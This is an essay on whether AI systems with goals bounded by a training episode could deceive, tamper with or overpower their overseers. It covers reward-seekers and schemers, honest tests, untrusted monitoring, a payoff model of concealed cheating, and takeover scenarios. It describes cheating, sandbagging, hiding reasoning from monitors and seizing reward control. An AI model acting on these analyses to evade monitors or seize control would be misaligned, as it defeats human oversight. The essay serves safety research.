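# Whether an AI whose goals end with its current episode could cause catastrophe by exploiting its overseers

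## What an episode is, and why it matters where an AI's goals stop

An AI's overseers are the people and automated systems that judge it, correct it and can stop it. The AI exploits them when it deliberately gets approval or reward by deceiving them, tampering with their instruments or overpowering them, instead of doing the task they intended. Many AI safety researchers think such exploitation could end in catastrophe, meaning a lasting loss of human control over AI or irreversible harm on a comparable scale. The usual argument involves an AI with long-range plans that behaves well under supervision now so that it can take power later. Researchers disagree about how much of the danger remains if the AI wants only a good result on its current task.

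The disagreement depends on how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, an AI attempts a task, and an evaluator (a person, a program or another AI) gives the attempt a score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the AI's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software on its own. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus the score of a reward model, typically a second AI that imitates human ratings.

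Training of this kind does not settle what the AI ends up wanting. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that the algorithm makes highly rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which internal objectives, if any, produce them. Mallen uses "wanting" a result to mean only that one can predict an AI's choices by supposing that it picks whatever it expects to bring about that result.

### Two concepts of an episode

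*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share one reward. An episode can be shorter or longer than a transcript, which is the record of one continuous session. If developers reward an AI for writing code and then, in the same session, reward it separately for confessing to any cheating, the session contains two episodes. Many sessions form a single episode if developers pool the work from them and reward the pooled result.

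Carlsmith's "incentivized episode" is the period after an action for which training penalizes the AI if it ignores consequences that fall within that period. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the weights. It may well be much shorter. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the "intuitive episode", which is whatever natural-looking unit developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess, a chat with a user or a coding task.

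The period that developers call an episode can differ, without anyone noticing, from the period over which training teaches an agent to maximize reward. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Taking always earns one more point that day, but an agent that always gives ends up with about ten times as much over the long run. If each day is labelled an episode and the label is accurate, training should produce an agent that takes. Krueger and colleagues (2020) ran similar tests on simple agents in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts behaviour directly according to the reward earned, taught the agents to take. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, sometimes taught them to give, even though the experimenters had set the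 algorithm to ignore rewards from later days. In one set of five agents, two gave almost 90% of the time.

Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent in the habit of giving usually starts its day with a gift from the day before. That gift counts toward the average for "give", which makes giving look better than it is on the day. In a more practical case, training a language model with the standard architecture rewards it for doing some work that only helps it predict later fragments of text, even though predicting a single fragment looks like a natural episode. So a developer who wants to know how far ahead training pushes an AI to look has to examine the algorithm, and preferably run the experiment.

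The boundary of the incentivized episode can also be unclear. A manager might reward an agent today for a decision that she expects to raise profits next year. Only her forecast affects the agent's weights, but if she forecasts well, the agent's best way to please her may be to care about next year's profits. Carlsmith still counts that goal as lying beyond the episode, because only a prediction of the consequences affected the weights, though he admits that a precise definition gets tricky. One commenter called the concept confused because it rules out by definition something that may only be rare in practice. That objection mostly concerns how likely long-range goals are to arise. The concept is clear enough for asking what an AI *without* such goals would do, and it picks out nearly the same thing as shared reward, because consequences affect the weights through reward.

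Events before the end of an episode can fully satisfy a within-episode goal, while a beyond-episode goal depends on what happens afterwards or in other episodes. An AI can have a within-episode goal without having any notion of an episode. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer is honest and is indifferent to everything the answer leads to. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem might want only to solve it in those five minutes. Or it might want the problem solved at any time, and spend its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to work on it over the next century. Training would penalize the letter, but it would not penalize a model that had the same open-ended goal and simply worked on the problem, so short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a toy test in which pressing a button adds 1 point in this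 episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should press it, unless it reasons that its earlier selves make the same choice it does, so that if it holds back, they will have held back too.

### Three meanings of "myopia"

Researchers call an agent myopic when it disregards consequences past some limit, and they use at least three different limits. Abram Demski's *IID vs Myopia* gives a notation for two of them, in which *f*(*n*, *i*) is the weight the agent gives to the *i*th reward when making its *n*th decision. Under what Demski calls absolute myopia, *f*(*n*, *i*) is 1 when *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise, so the agent considers only the very next reward when making each decision. Under episodic myopia, *f*(*n*, *i*) is 1 when *n* and *i* fall in the same episode and 0 otherwise.

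Caring about a single action also has a looser form. Basic policy-gradient algorithms reinforce an action at step *t* in proportion to its return,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. Redwood Research describes an AI that wants a high return on the action it is taking and has no regard for the others. Developers usually give language models a single reward at the end. Every action then has the same return, and this AI behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. The two separate once developers credit actions individually, as Farquhar and colleagues do in *MONA* (2025), a training method that leaves an agent with no incentive to influence the rewards of its own later actions.

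The third limit is calendar time. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an AI is myopic in this sense if it does not care what happens years from now. A limit on how many decisions an AI makes does not determine how many days it takes to make them. For example, an AI that has learned to finish within a hundred clicks has a limit in what Carlsmith calls "model time", but those clicks may take a month if the user goes on holiday partway through.

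Suppose a coding agent has thirty days to rebuild a payment system. It gets one reward at the end for the finished system, and a reviewer also gives each change a mark that counts for that change alone. On the first day the agent finds a way to weaken the final tests, but doing so would earn it a poor mark for that day's work. An agent that cares only about the mark for its current action, or only about what happens this week, would leave the tests alone. An agent that cares about the whole thirty-day episode would weaken them, and it could pursue the plan for a month while still counting as myopic.

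Suppose the agent discovers that a small edit would raise the score of another instance (a running copy of the same model) whose separate task ends tomorrow. The agent that cares only about its own episode gains nothing by making the edit, but the agent with the one-week horizon will make it if it counts other instances' rewards as its own. Calling an AI myopic is therefore reassuring only if we know which limit applies. The episode is the limit that matters for most of the dispute about catastrophe.

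### The argument for catastrophe, and its last premise

The argument that deliberate exploitation of overseers leads to catastrophe has four premises:

1. The AI understands how its overseers judge it.
2. It can outwit or overpower them.
3. It wants something that exploiting them would serve.
4. What it wants reaches past the end of the episode. *(This is the premise in dispute.)*

If all four hold, the AI has both a reason and the means to exploit its overseers in ways that make them permanently lose control.

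The list adapts Carlsmith's three requirements for an AI that fakes good behaviour to gain power. The AI must understand its situation, have a beyond-episode goal, and believe that earning reward now will serve that goal by bringing power to itself or other AIs. He expects advanced AIs that do real work on the open internet to meet the first requirement by default, since understanding their situation helps them do the work. Premise 2 depends on how capable the AI is compared with its overseers, and developers can partly influence this because they choose what access to give the AI and how closely to watch it.

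There is some evidence for premise 3. Redwood Research reports that current AIs routinely write the expected answers to tests into their code, train on data reserved for testing, and play down problems in their own work. This behaviour makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, because a habit picked up in training could produce the same behaviour without any general desire for reward.

Premise 4 gives the AI a reason to wait. In Carlsmith's example, no AI could take over for at least six months. An AI that wants only reward within a shorter episode then has no incentive to help prepare a takeover, and would report another AI's preparations if doing so earned it reward. An AI with a beyond-episode goal may start preparing at once. It may also accept a lower reward now in order to hide what it can do or plant flaws in software for later use.

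One can doubt that AIs will have beyond-episode goals, or that the argument needs this premise. On the first point, Carlsmith's gut estimate was a probability of about 25% that training a capable, goal-directed model by the standard methods of 2023 would yield one that performs well in substantial part to gain power later. On the second, an AI that wants only the reward for today's task still satisfies premise 3, and it is far from obvious what it would do if it could overpower its overseers.

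### Reward-seekers, fitness-seekers and schemers

If one of the coding agent's tests were wrong and required an output the user plainly did not want, an agent that shared its developers' intentions would write the correct code, fail that test and explain why.

An episode reward-seeker wants only high reward on the current episode. It writes code that satisfies the faulty test, and it would also rewrite the test file if it could do so unobserved. Carlsmith compares this kind of AI to an employee who values a good performance review for its own sake, not for the raise it might bring. These AIs can differ in what they count as reward. One might care about the number in the log, and another about the number that the algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Given a bug that let it alter either number but not both, each would alter the one it cares about.

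Mallen uses the term "fitness-seeker" for a wider class of AIs that want reward, reinforcement of the present action, deployment, or some other close cause of their own selection. An AI is selected when training and the developers' choices keep its current tendencies and put them to use. The episode reward-seeker is one kind of fitness-seeker. Another is the influence-seeker, which wants to be the AI doing the work after release. It would accept a lower score and leave the test file alone if it thought that tampering might lead developers to withdraw it. The influence-seeker's goal lies outside the training episode, so not every fitness-seeker has within-episode goals.

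A schemer performs well in training so that it will be selected and can later gain power, which it wants in order to achieve a goal that extends beyond the episode. As a coding agent, it might satisfy the faulty test or politely flag it, depending on which seemed more likely to get it installed on a company's servers, where it could later create a backdoor for itself. By definition, premise 4 is true of a schemer and false of an episode reward-seeker.

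An episode reward-seeker, an influence-seeker and a schemer might all write the same code in ordinary work. An honest test, which truthfully offers an AI control of its own reward in a contained setting, should in principle distinguish the reward-seeker from the other two. The reward-seeker accepts, even knowing that developers will then try to train the tendency away. The influence-seeker declines so that its goals stay hidden, and a schemer has the same reason to decline. Real systems will probably be mixtures of these types, as Carlsmith and Redwood Research both expect, and even a little long-term ambition in an AI that mostly wants reward could matter a lot.

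### Three positions

Researchers who drop premise 4 have reached three different conclusions:

- Bounded goals cap the damage, because an AI that wants nothing after the episode has no reason to work towards power that would arrive later.
- Bounded goals are motive enough to seize control, because for a sufficiently capable AI the surest way to secure even one episode's reward is to take the decision out of human hands.
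- Bounded goals lead to catastrophe by indirect routes, because an AI that never seeks control can still do worthless safety work that passes inspection, drift towards larger goals during use, or serve whoever else offers it reward.

A single author can hold parts of all three positions. Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers notably safer than schemers, but still expects them to take over if they become vastly more capable than people. It thinks the main near-term danger is work that only looks good.

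## The case that goals ending with the episode limit the damage

Carlsmith expects an AI that wants only a good result on its current episode to lie, cheat and try to take over the process that sets its reward if it gets the opportunity. He nevertheless considers schemers the most frightening kind of misaligned AI, meaning an AI with goals its developers did not intend. This is because he is worried about a period when AI systems have roughly human ability and can't yet escape or take over, but could do a great deal of research on making their successors safe. He most fears misalignment that spoils this research or leads the AI to work towards a later takeover. While people remain in control, they can deal with a reward-seeking AI partly by keeping it away from the process that sets its reward.

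Redwood Research expects even fitness-seekers to take over once they far surpass people, so the claim that bounded goals limit the damage is most defensible for the period before then.

### Too little time for a takeover

An AI whose goals end with its current episode gains nothing by preparing a takeover that it can't complete before the episode ends. Whether it has enough time depends on how many actions it can take as well as how many days the episode lasts. Redwood Research argues that an AI that receives its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity irreversibly in the few steps it has.

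A deadline also tends to make a goal more modest. Carlsmith compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of time and space with one that must make between three and five by 5 pm today. The second AI can get more than 99% of what it wants without a destructive grab for power, at least if it isn't arbitrarily powerful. That condition matters because a very capable AI with a modest goal, such as solving a maths problem correctly, might seize huge amounts of computing power to check its answer again and again.

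The argument also requires that the AI's goals really do end with the episode. An AI that wants the number recorded as its reward never to be edited has a reason to guard the database forever, even after the episode is over. Carlsmith thinks developers could produce such an AI by accident if they regularly changed old rewards, though he would no longer call it an episode reward-seeker. He also concedes that the argument weakens as episodes get longer, and that developers may want long episodes to train AIs for long tasks.

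### Wants that cost little to meet

Developers can easily satisfy an AI that wants a high score from a grader, since giving one takes no resources. They can also satisfy an AI that wants a real update to its weights by updating a copy they never use, as long as the AI doesn't mind which copy does the important work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give AIs what they want in such cases. The essay compares an AI's desire for reward to human hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food without stealing.

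In the essay's example, an AI would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% risk of getting 0. Developers give it a reward of 1 at the end of every task unless they catch it undermining them, and add a small bonus for good work. Rebellion then appeals to the AI only if it is more confident that it would win than that the developers will keep rewarding it. If the AI also has some wish to be helpful, that wish may then have more influence on its behavior.

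The scheme could backfire with an AI that has mixed motives. If nine-tenths of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and the rest is a long-term desire for power, satisfying the easy part leaves the desire for power to drive its behavior, although the AI would still want to avoid being caught and losing its payments. An influence-seeking AI that wants to do the most important work in the company is hard to satisfy from the start. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. Redwood Research tried this with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 charity donation plus $5 for finishing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Two attempts are too few to show what the model wants, but they show that asking may not be enough to find out.

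### Instances that want different things

The copies of a typical schemer all work for the same long-term outcome, whereas a reward-seeking instance wants reward only for itself. Developers can exploit this by having one copy of a model watch another, a method called untrusted monitoring. The monitor gains nothing by hiding the other copy's misbehaviour, and may get a low score for doing so.

If an AI's goals end with the episode, a copy that monitors another copy's work reports an attack because it expects a reward for the report. Redwood Research considers this a large but temporary advantage over schemers. Once the working copy can devise attacks that developers wouldn't recognize as misbehaviour even after careful inspection, the monitor can no longer expect that reward. The working copy might also persuade the monitor not to report an attack, for example by promising to reward it after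 a takeover. Whether many copies with separate goals could cooperate on a larger scale is also disputed.

### No stake in sabotaging later safety work

Carlsmith uses "early undermining" for sabotage that an AI commits while people still control it, to make a later takeover easier. Examples include security holes in a laboratory's code and safety research designed to fail in ways that help the AI. A reward-seeker has no reason to do this if the takeover would come after the episode. It may well still produce bad research that impresses its evaluators. Carlsmith compares this to software written to impress a boss who knows nothing about computers, and a schemer's research to software written to embezzle money from the company. A weak supervisor could miss the faults in both, but only the embezzler's faults were put there to do damage. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the reward-seeker's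 bad research could do.

Reward-seekers also have less reason to hide what they can do. Suppose developers want to know whether a certain computer can be hacked to show a blue banana on its screen. They can't hack it themselves, but they can check the screen, so they offer full reward if the banana appears. A reward-seeker will do this if it can. A schemer might fail on purpose to keep its hacking ability secret, and training couldn't easily correct this, because it can reinforce a successful attempt only if the AI makes one. Redwood Research adds that most fitness-seekers could be trained to write convincing fake attacks for testing monitors, whereas a schemer might hold back its best ideas.

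The contrast between schemers and reward-seekers is less sharp if schemers are cautious. If developers caught a schemer planting a security hole, they could study a naturally occurring example of scheming and use it as a powerful warning to others. A schemer might therefore not try anything like this until it was almost sure of success. Until then, as Carlsmith acknowledges, it would behave much like a reward-seeker.

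### Misbehaviour that comes early

A schemer can wait for years, but an episode reward-seeker has only the current episode to get what it wants, so it has little reason to care if someone discovers its cheating next month. Redwood Research therefore expects developers to see strong evidence of misalignment before fitness-seekers become dangerous. The evidence might be a new kind of cheating or a brazen attempt to rescue a failing task. Developers can also look for such evidence by withholding some high-quality checks from training and seeing whether the AI does worse on them.

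In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) detected one such trait, reward-seeking, in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

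So developers can watch an AI's sensitivity to the grader grow during training, but they can't yet tell what motivates it. An AI that pleases the grader as an end in itself would show the same sensitivity as one that does so to gain power later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the experiment, says current models are probably the first kind but offers no established way to check.

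The argument from visibility also depends on someone looking where the misbehaviour happens. Hochberg (2026) recounts in *Fixed or just hidden?* that when agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI recognized them as its own only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Redwood Research worries about a less dramatic possibility, in which the misbehaviour is frequent and well known but never incriminating enough to make anyone stop.

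### How an honest test works

Developers need not wait for an AI to misbehave in the wild. Karnofsky (2023), in *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, suggests giving it an opportunity to misbehave that really will pay. Such a test has three steps:

1. Developers place the AI in a sealed computing environment and tell it, truthfully, that it can control everything that determines its reward.
2. They let it do as it likes. They don't interrupt it, penalize it or train the behaviour away when it happens.
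3. They see whether it bypasses the task and gives itself the maximum reward.

An episode reward-seeker should take the offer because the reward is available now. If the developers respond by withdrawing the model, they will do so after the episode, and the AI doesn't care what happens then. In a variant of the test, developers give the AI good evidence that it will be rewarded for dishonest or harmful behaviour in this episode.

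The second step matters because misbehaving in the test has to get the AI what it wants. Carlsmith points out that an AI might want the training algorithm to reinforce its behaviour. If developers plan to train against whatever it does in the test, that AI has no incentive to misbehave, and they will learn nothing.

A schemer is much harder to get to reveal itself than a reward-seeker because developers don't know what to offer it. They could give it a cluster of computers to use as it pleases, but it may want something that no isolated cluster can provide. Even if the cluster appeals to it, the schemer can expect far more if it keeps quiet and later escapes human control. A reward-seeker whose goals end with the episode has no such reason to wait. Carlsmith thinks that once a test has identified a reward-seeker, developers can predict what incentives it will respond to and use it for tasks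 whose results they can check.

An honest test is the opposite of a trap, in which developers deceive the AI into thinking, for example, that it has a chance to escape. A clever enough AI may see through traps. Carlsmith cites Paul Christiano's extreme example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. When Christiano wrote in 2019, people had no prospect of factoring that number, so the AI could be sure that no human tester had faked the situation.

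### Why an AI might not believe the offer

An AI can't always tell an honest test from a trap, because it can't verify that developers won't step in as soon as it touches the reward. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) gives good reasons for suspicion: people routinely lie to AIs when testing them, developers control most of what an AI sees and believes, and no law forbids defrauding an AI.

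Some models already show signs of this suspicion. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference openly, one model identified it as a trap and did what OpenAI's leadership wanted instead. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, likewise took a conflict between grader and users for a test and wrote the code users would prefer. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases show only that such reasoning occurs. The reasoning still complicates honest tests, because a reward-seeker that expects a reward for restraint will turn down a genuine offer. It will look well behaved even though it would cheat if it expected a reward for cheating.

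A refusal is therefore weak evidence of an AI's goals, since it could come from a well-meaning AI, a schemer, an influence-seeker or a reward-seeker that suspects a trick. An acceptance can also mislead developers. Redwood Research considers an AI that mostly wants reward but has a slight interest in long-term power. It would probably accept, because the immediate reward outweighs that interest. But it might lose almost no reward by planting a hidden flaw in some software, so it could still engage in early undermining.

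Forethought proposes that a company reserve a special pair of markers for statements it promises are true. The company would strip the markers from user input, log each use and publish a quarterly report on whether it had kept to the policy. Public discussion of the policy would then enter later models' training data. An AI could still suspect that the company had forged the whole record, though Forethought thinks advanced models might be able to tell whether it had. Such a policy would help little if the company broke it, and AIs that learn during use would probably find out.

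### When developers see the warning and carry on

Developers who discover a misaligned AI still have to decide what to do with it. Redwood Research describes a triple bind in which they can deploy a model they know to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or lose the race to their competitors. Ajeya Cotra anticipated this pressure in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022). She argued that powerful AI could bring enormous medical, economic and military benefits before it became able to take over, and that companies would have strong reasons to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically.

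Much of the evidence would be ambiguous. If researchers train away the bad behaviour they find and then find less of it over time, the AI may be becoming safer, or it may be getting better at working out what they test for.

In Cotra's account of how the second possibility could come about, a company catches its AI breaking security rules and gives those actions a large negative reward. The AI then does fewer things that the company can detect, and it can now earn the most reward by avoiding any misdeed that people could later discover and punish. A swift coup would still earn the maximum, because people could not penalize it afterward. Redwood Research calls this process a ratchet because each round of catching and punishing leaves an AI that is more patient or harder to detect.

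Redwood Research expects the ratchet to produce influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that no longer trust honest tests. Influence-seekers are a particularly natural result because they will do whatever gets them selected, including behaving well under inspection. The change might not have to be large. An AI that has always pursued reward could easily start to care about not being replaced once it sees that taking reward openly will get it replaced.

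Punishing an AI for cheating can also make it plan further ahead. If developers audit old episodes and penalize the cheating they find, the AI's reward depends partly on the audit's result. Karnofsky notes that this in effect extends the episode to include the audit, so a reward-seeker has reason to think months ahead about how to avoid, prevent or manipulate it.

### When concealment pays

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that the problem arises because a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, recalls a similar result with digital organisms. An experimenter tested them and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents, and the organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop reproducing during it. In another experiment, researchers penalized a reasoning model whenever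 a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions in its written reasoning.

Hochberg's mathematical model shows when to expect this. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and costs the AI *k* in effort, and concealing it costs a further *c*. A monitor detects open cheating with probability *p* and concealed cheating with a lower probability *q*. Developers withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects either. The expected payoffs are:

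- open cheating: 1 − *p* − *k*
- concealed cheating: 1 − *q* − *k* − *c*

Concealment is the better choice whenever the reward it is expected to save, *p* − *q*, exceeds the effort of hiding, *c*. If a task has no honest solution, giving up earns 0, so the penalty stops concealed cheating only if *q* > 1 − *k* − *c*.

For example, suppose both costs are 0.05 and the monitor catches 90% of open cheating but 30% of concealed cheating. Open cheating then has an expected payoff of 0.05, and concealed cheating has one of 0.6. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating. If honest work on a solvable task has a payoff of 0.8 after subtracting effort, the AI will work honestly on tasks it is sure it can solve. It will cheat and conceal its cheating on any task it thinks has more than a 25% chance of being impossible. The developers will see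 far fewer alarms and may conclude that the penalty worked.

Adding a penalty to the lost reward increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating. The penalty can eliminate concealed cheating only if the monitor flags such cheating more often than honest work, and it may have to be several times the reward. If concealed cheating is very rare at first, it can take a long time to spread, so the penalty may appear to work for a while.

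This is a model of cheating on tasks and doesn't involve wanting power. It supports the first step of the ratchet, from open to hidden misbehaviour, much better than it supports the later step to an AI with long-term ambitions, which still rests on argument.

### Acting on a warning without hiding the problem

Besides penalizing cheating, developers can remove the reward for it, for instance by repairing the faulty test that made it possible. In Hochberg's model, concealment never benefits the AI if that reward is removed altogether. But developers can repair only the faults they know about, and they tend to learn of these from the same monitors that miss concealed cheating. They can also reward the AI for reporting that a task is impossible, and check some of the reports. If this reward is high enough, the AI gains more from reporting than from concealed cheating on the tasks where cheating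 is most tempting. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for correctly identifying broken tasks.

Developers could also detect misbehaviour without changing the reward it earned. Karnofsky proposed in 2023 that developers might treat a hack they discover afterwards as a legitimate success, so that the AI never learns to hide. According to Hochberg, OpenAI now does something similar. When its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. This keeps the monitors useful, but training still reinforces some of the behaviour they detect.

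If developers withdraw every AI that fails an honest test, they will end up deploying whichever AI doesn't confess, even if they never train on the results, and its goals may be no better. Redwood Research therefore thinks developers need to keep the tests out of training and also understand why a change to training improved the results, because the change may only have made the AI better at recognizing tests. This would not be especially difficult without competition. But if every training run produces a misaligned AI, honest tests will keep showing this, and somebody has to be willing to act on the results.

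A visible warning may be most useful as a way to gain time. Redwood Research hopes that clear evidence could justify a pause, or at least slower and more expensive training with better oversight, and thinks it quite plausible that this would break the ratchet. Karnofsky thinks developers should sometimes start over with a more principled method instead of correcting the AI they have. He thinks they are much better off than if they faced schemers, because they at least have a test that can reveal the danger. But he isn't sure that a principled method will be available, or that people will agree on what counts as one, and he expects some companies to train the bad behaviour away and announce that their systems are safe.

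## The case that one episode's reward is motive enough to seize control

Warnings and honest tests help only while people can still act on what they learn. They don't settle what an AI would do if it could overpower its overseers before the episode ended. Several researchers think a sufficiently capable AI would overpower them, even if it cared about nothing after the episode. People can withhold or lower a reward, and an AI that controls its own reward avoids that risk.

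### Alex and the swift coup

Ajeya Cotra's essay for Cold Takes follows a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research using an ordinary computer. Alex learns from human ratings and other measures of performance on a wide range of tasks. Training pushes it to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards up to the end of the current episode, so a goal that ends with the episode would fit its training.

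Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma keeps building the most powerful models it can and doesn't stop short of one that could defeat humanity. The second is that its training method works well enough to produce such a model. The third is that it trains away whatever bad behaviour it finds but takes only basic precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, she considers an AI takeover more likely than not. She is asking what would happen if companies were this reckless, not claiming that they will be.

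In the laboratory, Alex earns the most reward by pleasing its evaluators and occasionally deceiving them. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, including research on chips and on AI itself. Progress becomes so fast that Cotra compares the staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can now reward Alex only for crude results, such as rising profits. From here the argument has three steps:

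1. An AI with secure control of its own reward could give itself the maximum.
2. People won't always give it the maximum, because training works only if better results earn more, and because people make mistakes.
3. As the copies grow more capable, their chance of a successful takeover rises until an attempt has a higher expected reward than carrying on with the work.

In Cotra's view, Alex would be generalizing well, since it would be applying the skill it learned in training to a new situation. It also doesn't matter much what Alex counts as reward. If it cares about a number in a database, it can seize the data centre and edit the number. If it cares about certain people entering the number, it can take them hostage. If it wants people to believe it is doing a good job, it can show them fabricated records. In each case it also has to stop people from undoing what it has done, so securing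 the reward leads to a struggle for control.

The argument has to be narrowed for an AI with a bounded goal. Cotra often describes a takeover as securing high reward for an indefinite period, but an episode reward-seeker gains nothing from reward that arrives after its episode. The third step still works, because it depends only on comparing expected rewards, but the coup has to succeed and yield its reward before the episode ends. Cotra also expects a takeover if Alex turns out to have some other long-term motive. That may be right, but it assumes the AI has long-term goals, which is the premise in dispute.

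### Mistaking the message for its meaning

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from a problem with learning from reward. People send an agent a reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

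In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box whose display rates the state of the world on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out, it puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on it tries to raise the number the camera sees, whatever the box displays.

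This requires an agent that doesn't start out strongly favoring either hypothesis, will test both if testing risks little reward, and can interfere with its own feedback. It doesn't require a long horizon, because an agent with an hour left also has a reason to hold up the paper if it can run the test and use the answer to get more reward within the hour, or if it already learned the answer in training.

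The step from tampering to catastrophe does depend on the horizon. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already argued that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain unlimited power so that it can intervene in its reward. In the magic-box example, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human will damage the camera. The agent therefore competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth and, if it wins, leaves them none to live on. But an agent that only needs the camera to work until five o'clock doesn't need to guard against asteroids. It may still want to stop a technician from removing the paper, but that takes far less energy.

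Cohen and Hutter themselves suggest a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation in environments that include people. But they evidently don't think a short horizon fully solves the problem, since the technical paper lists myopia among the proposed remedies they have concerns about.

### When force is more reliable than goodwill

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls his version of the argument "outcome enforcement". He shares some of the scepticism about whether a goal as modest as one episode's reward would directly motivate an AI to take over the world. But he worries that people who could easily give the AI what it wants might not do so, because they are unpredictable and may by then be caught up in a chaotic shift in the balance of power. Once the AI is capable enough, taking its reward by force and fending off any interference may be more reliable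 than relying on them.

On this account, even an AI that wants little can be dangerous if it trusts its own strength more than it trusts people. However, Mallen's strongest reason for distrust applies to AIs with some longer-term notion of success, which can hardly count on people to respect their interests once people have built far more powerful systems. It applies less to an episode reward-seeker, which needs people to keep their word only until the episode ends.

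The takeover might involve little open conflict. If earlier AIs have filled a company with work that merely looks good, the developers may have almost no idea what is happening, and a capable AI could steer the project where it liked. Mallen also thinks somewhat weaker AIs might start unmonitored copies of themselves on the company's computers, perhaps just to look around. Having already broken the rules, such a copy might decide to hide what it had done until people could no longer correct it. But an unmonitored copy probably doesn't expect to be trained either, so, as Mallen points out, a reward-seeking copy has no clear reason to help the instance that launched it.

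Mallen is not certain that AIs will still be fitness-seekers by the time they could easily take over. Competition and reflection may favour more ambitious motives, and developers may eventually shape an AI's thinking directly instead of selecting AIs by their behaviour.

### A one-shot calculation

The comparison at the heart of these arguments is easy to write down. Let 0 be no reward and 1 be full reward for the episode. Honest work earns an expected reward of *h*. An attempt to seize control succeeds with probability *p* and then earns 1, while a failed attempt earns 0. The expected reward from an attempt is

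*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

so an AI that cares only about expected reward will try to seize control when *p* > *h*. The figures below are invented, but they show how differently this can turn out.

| Situation | *h* | *p* | Better choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 0.95 | 0.5 | Honest work | 0.45 |
| Impossible task | 0.02 | 0.05 | Seizing control | 0.03 |
| Vastly superhuman AI | 0.99 | 0.999 | Seizing control | 0.009 |

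On the ordinary task, the AI would win a struggle for control half the time, but it works honestly because it can get a good reward that way and a struggle would put that reward at risk.

The impossible task leaves the AI with almost nothing to lose, so it makes an attempt that has only a 5% chance of success. Developers would probably see some failures first, but if twenty AIs made independent attempts at these odds, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64%. Existing systems show some sign of this desperation. Redwood Research reports that current models seem particularly likely to misbehave on very ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed without cheating or lying.

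Cotra and Mallen mainly have the superhuman AI in mind. People treat it well and it can expect 99% of the reward by cooperating, yet it seizes control to gain another 0.009 of the reward. Good treatment can prevent this only if people can make the reward more certain than the AI could make it by force. However, such a small gain is a very weak motive for seizing control.

### What the calculation leaves out

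An AI with an impossible task doesn't need to overthrow its overseers if it can quietly rewrite the test file. Let *c* be the probability that such an edit would go uncorrected until the end of the episode. Seizing control is then the best choice only if *p* is greater than both *h* and *c*. If *c* is 0.6, the AI in the second row of the table will cheat and leave its overseers in charge. Changing a number in a database is usually much easier than taking over a company, let alone the world, so a takeover becomes attractive only when people would probably catch and reverse any smaller cheat. Better monitoring reduces *c*, which could make a takeover relatively more attractive, although it should also reduce *p*.

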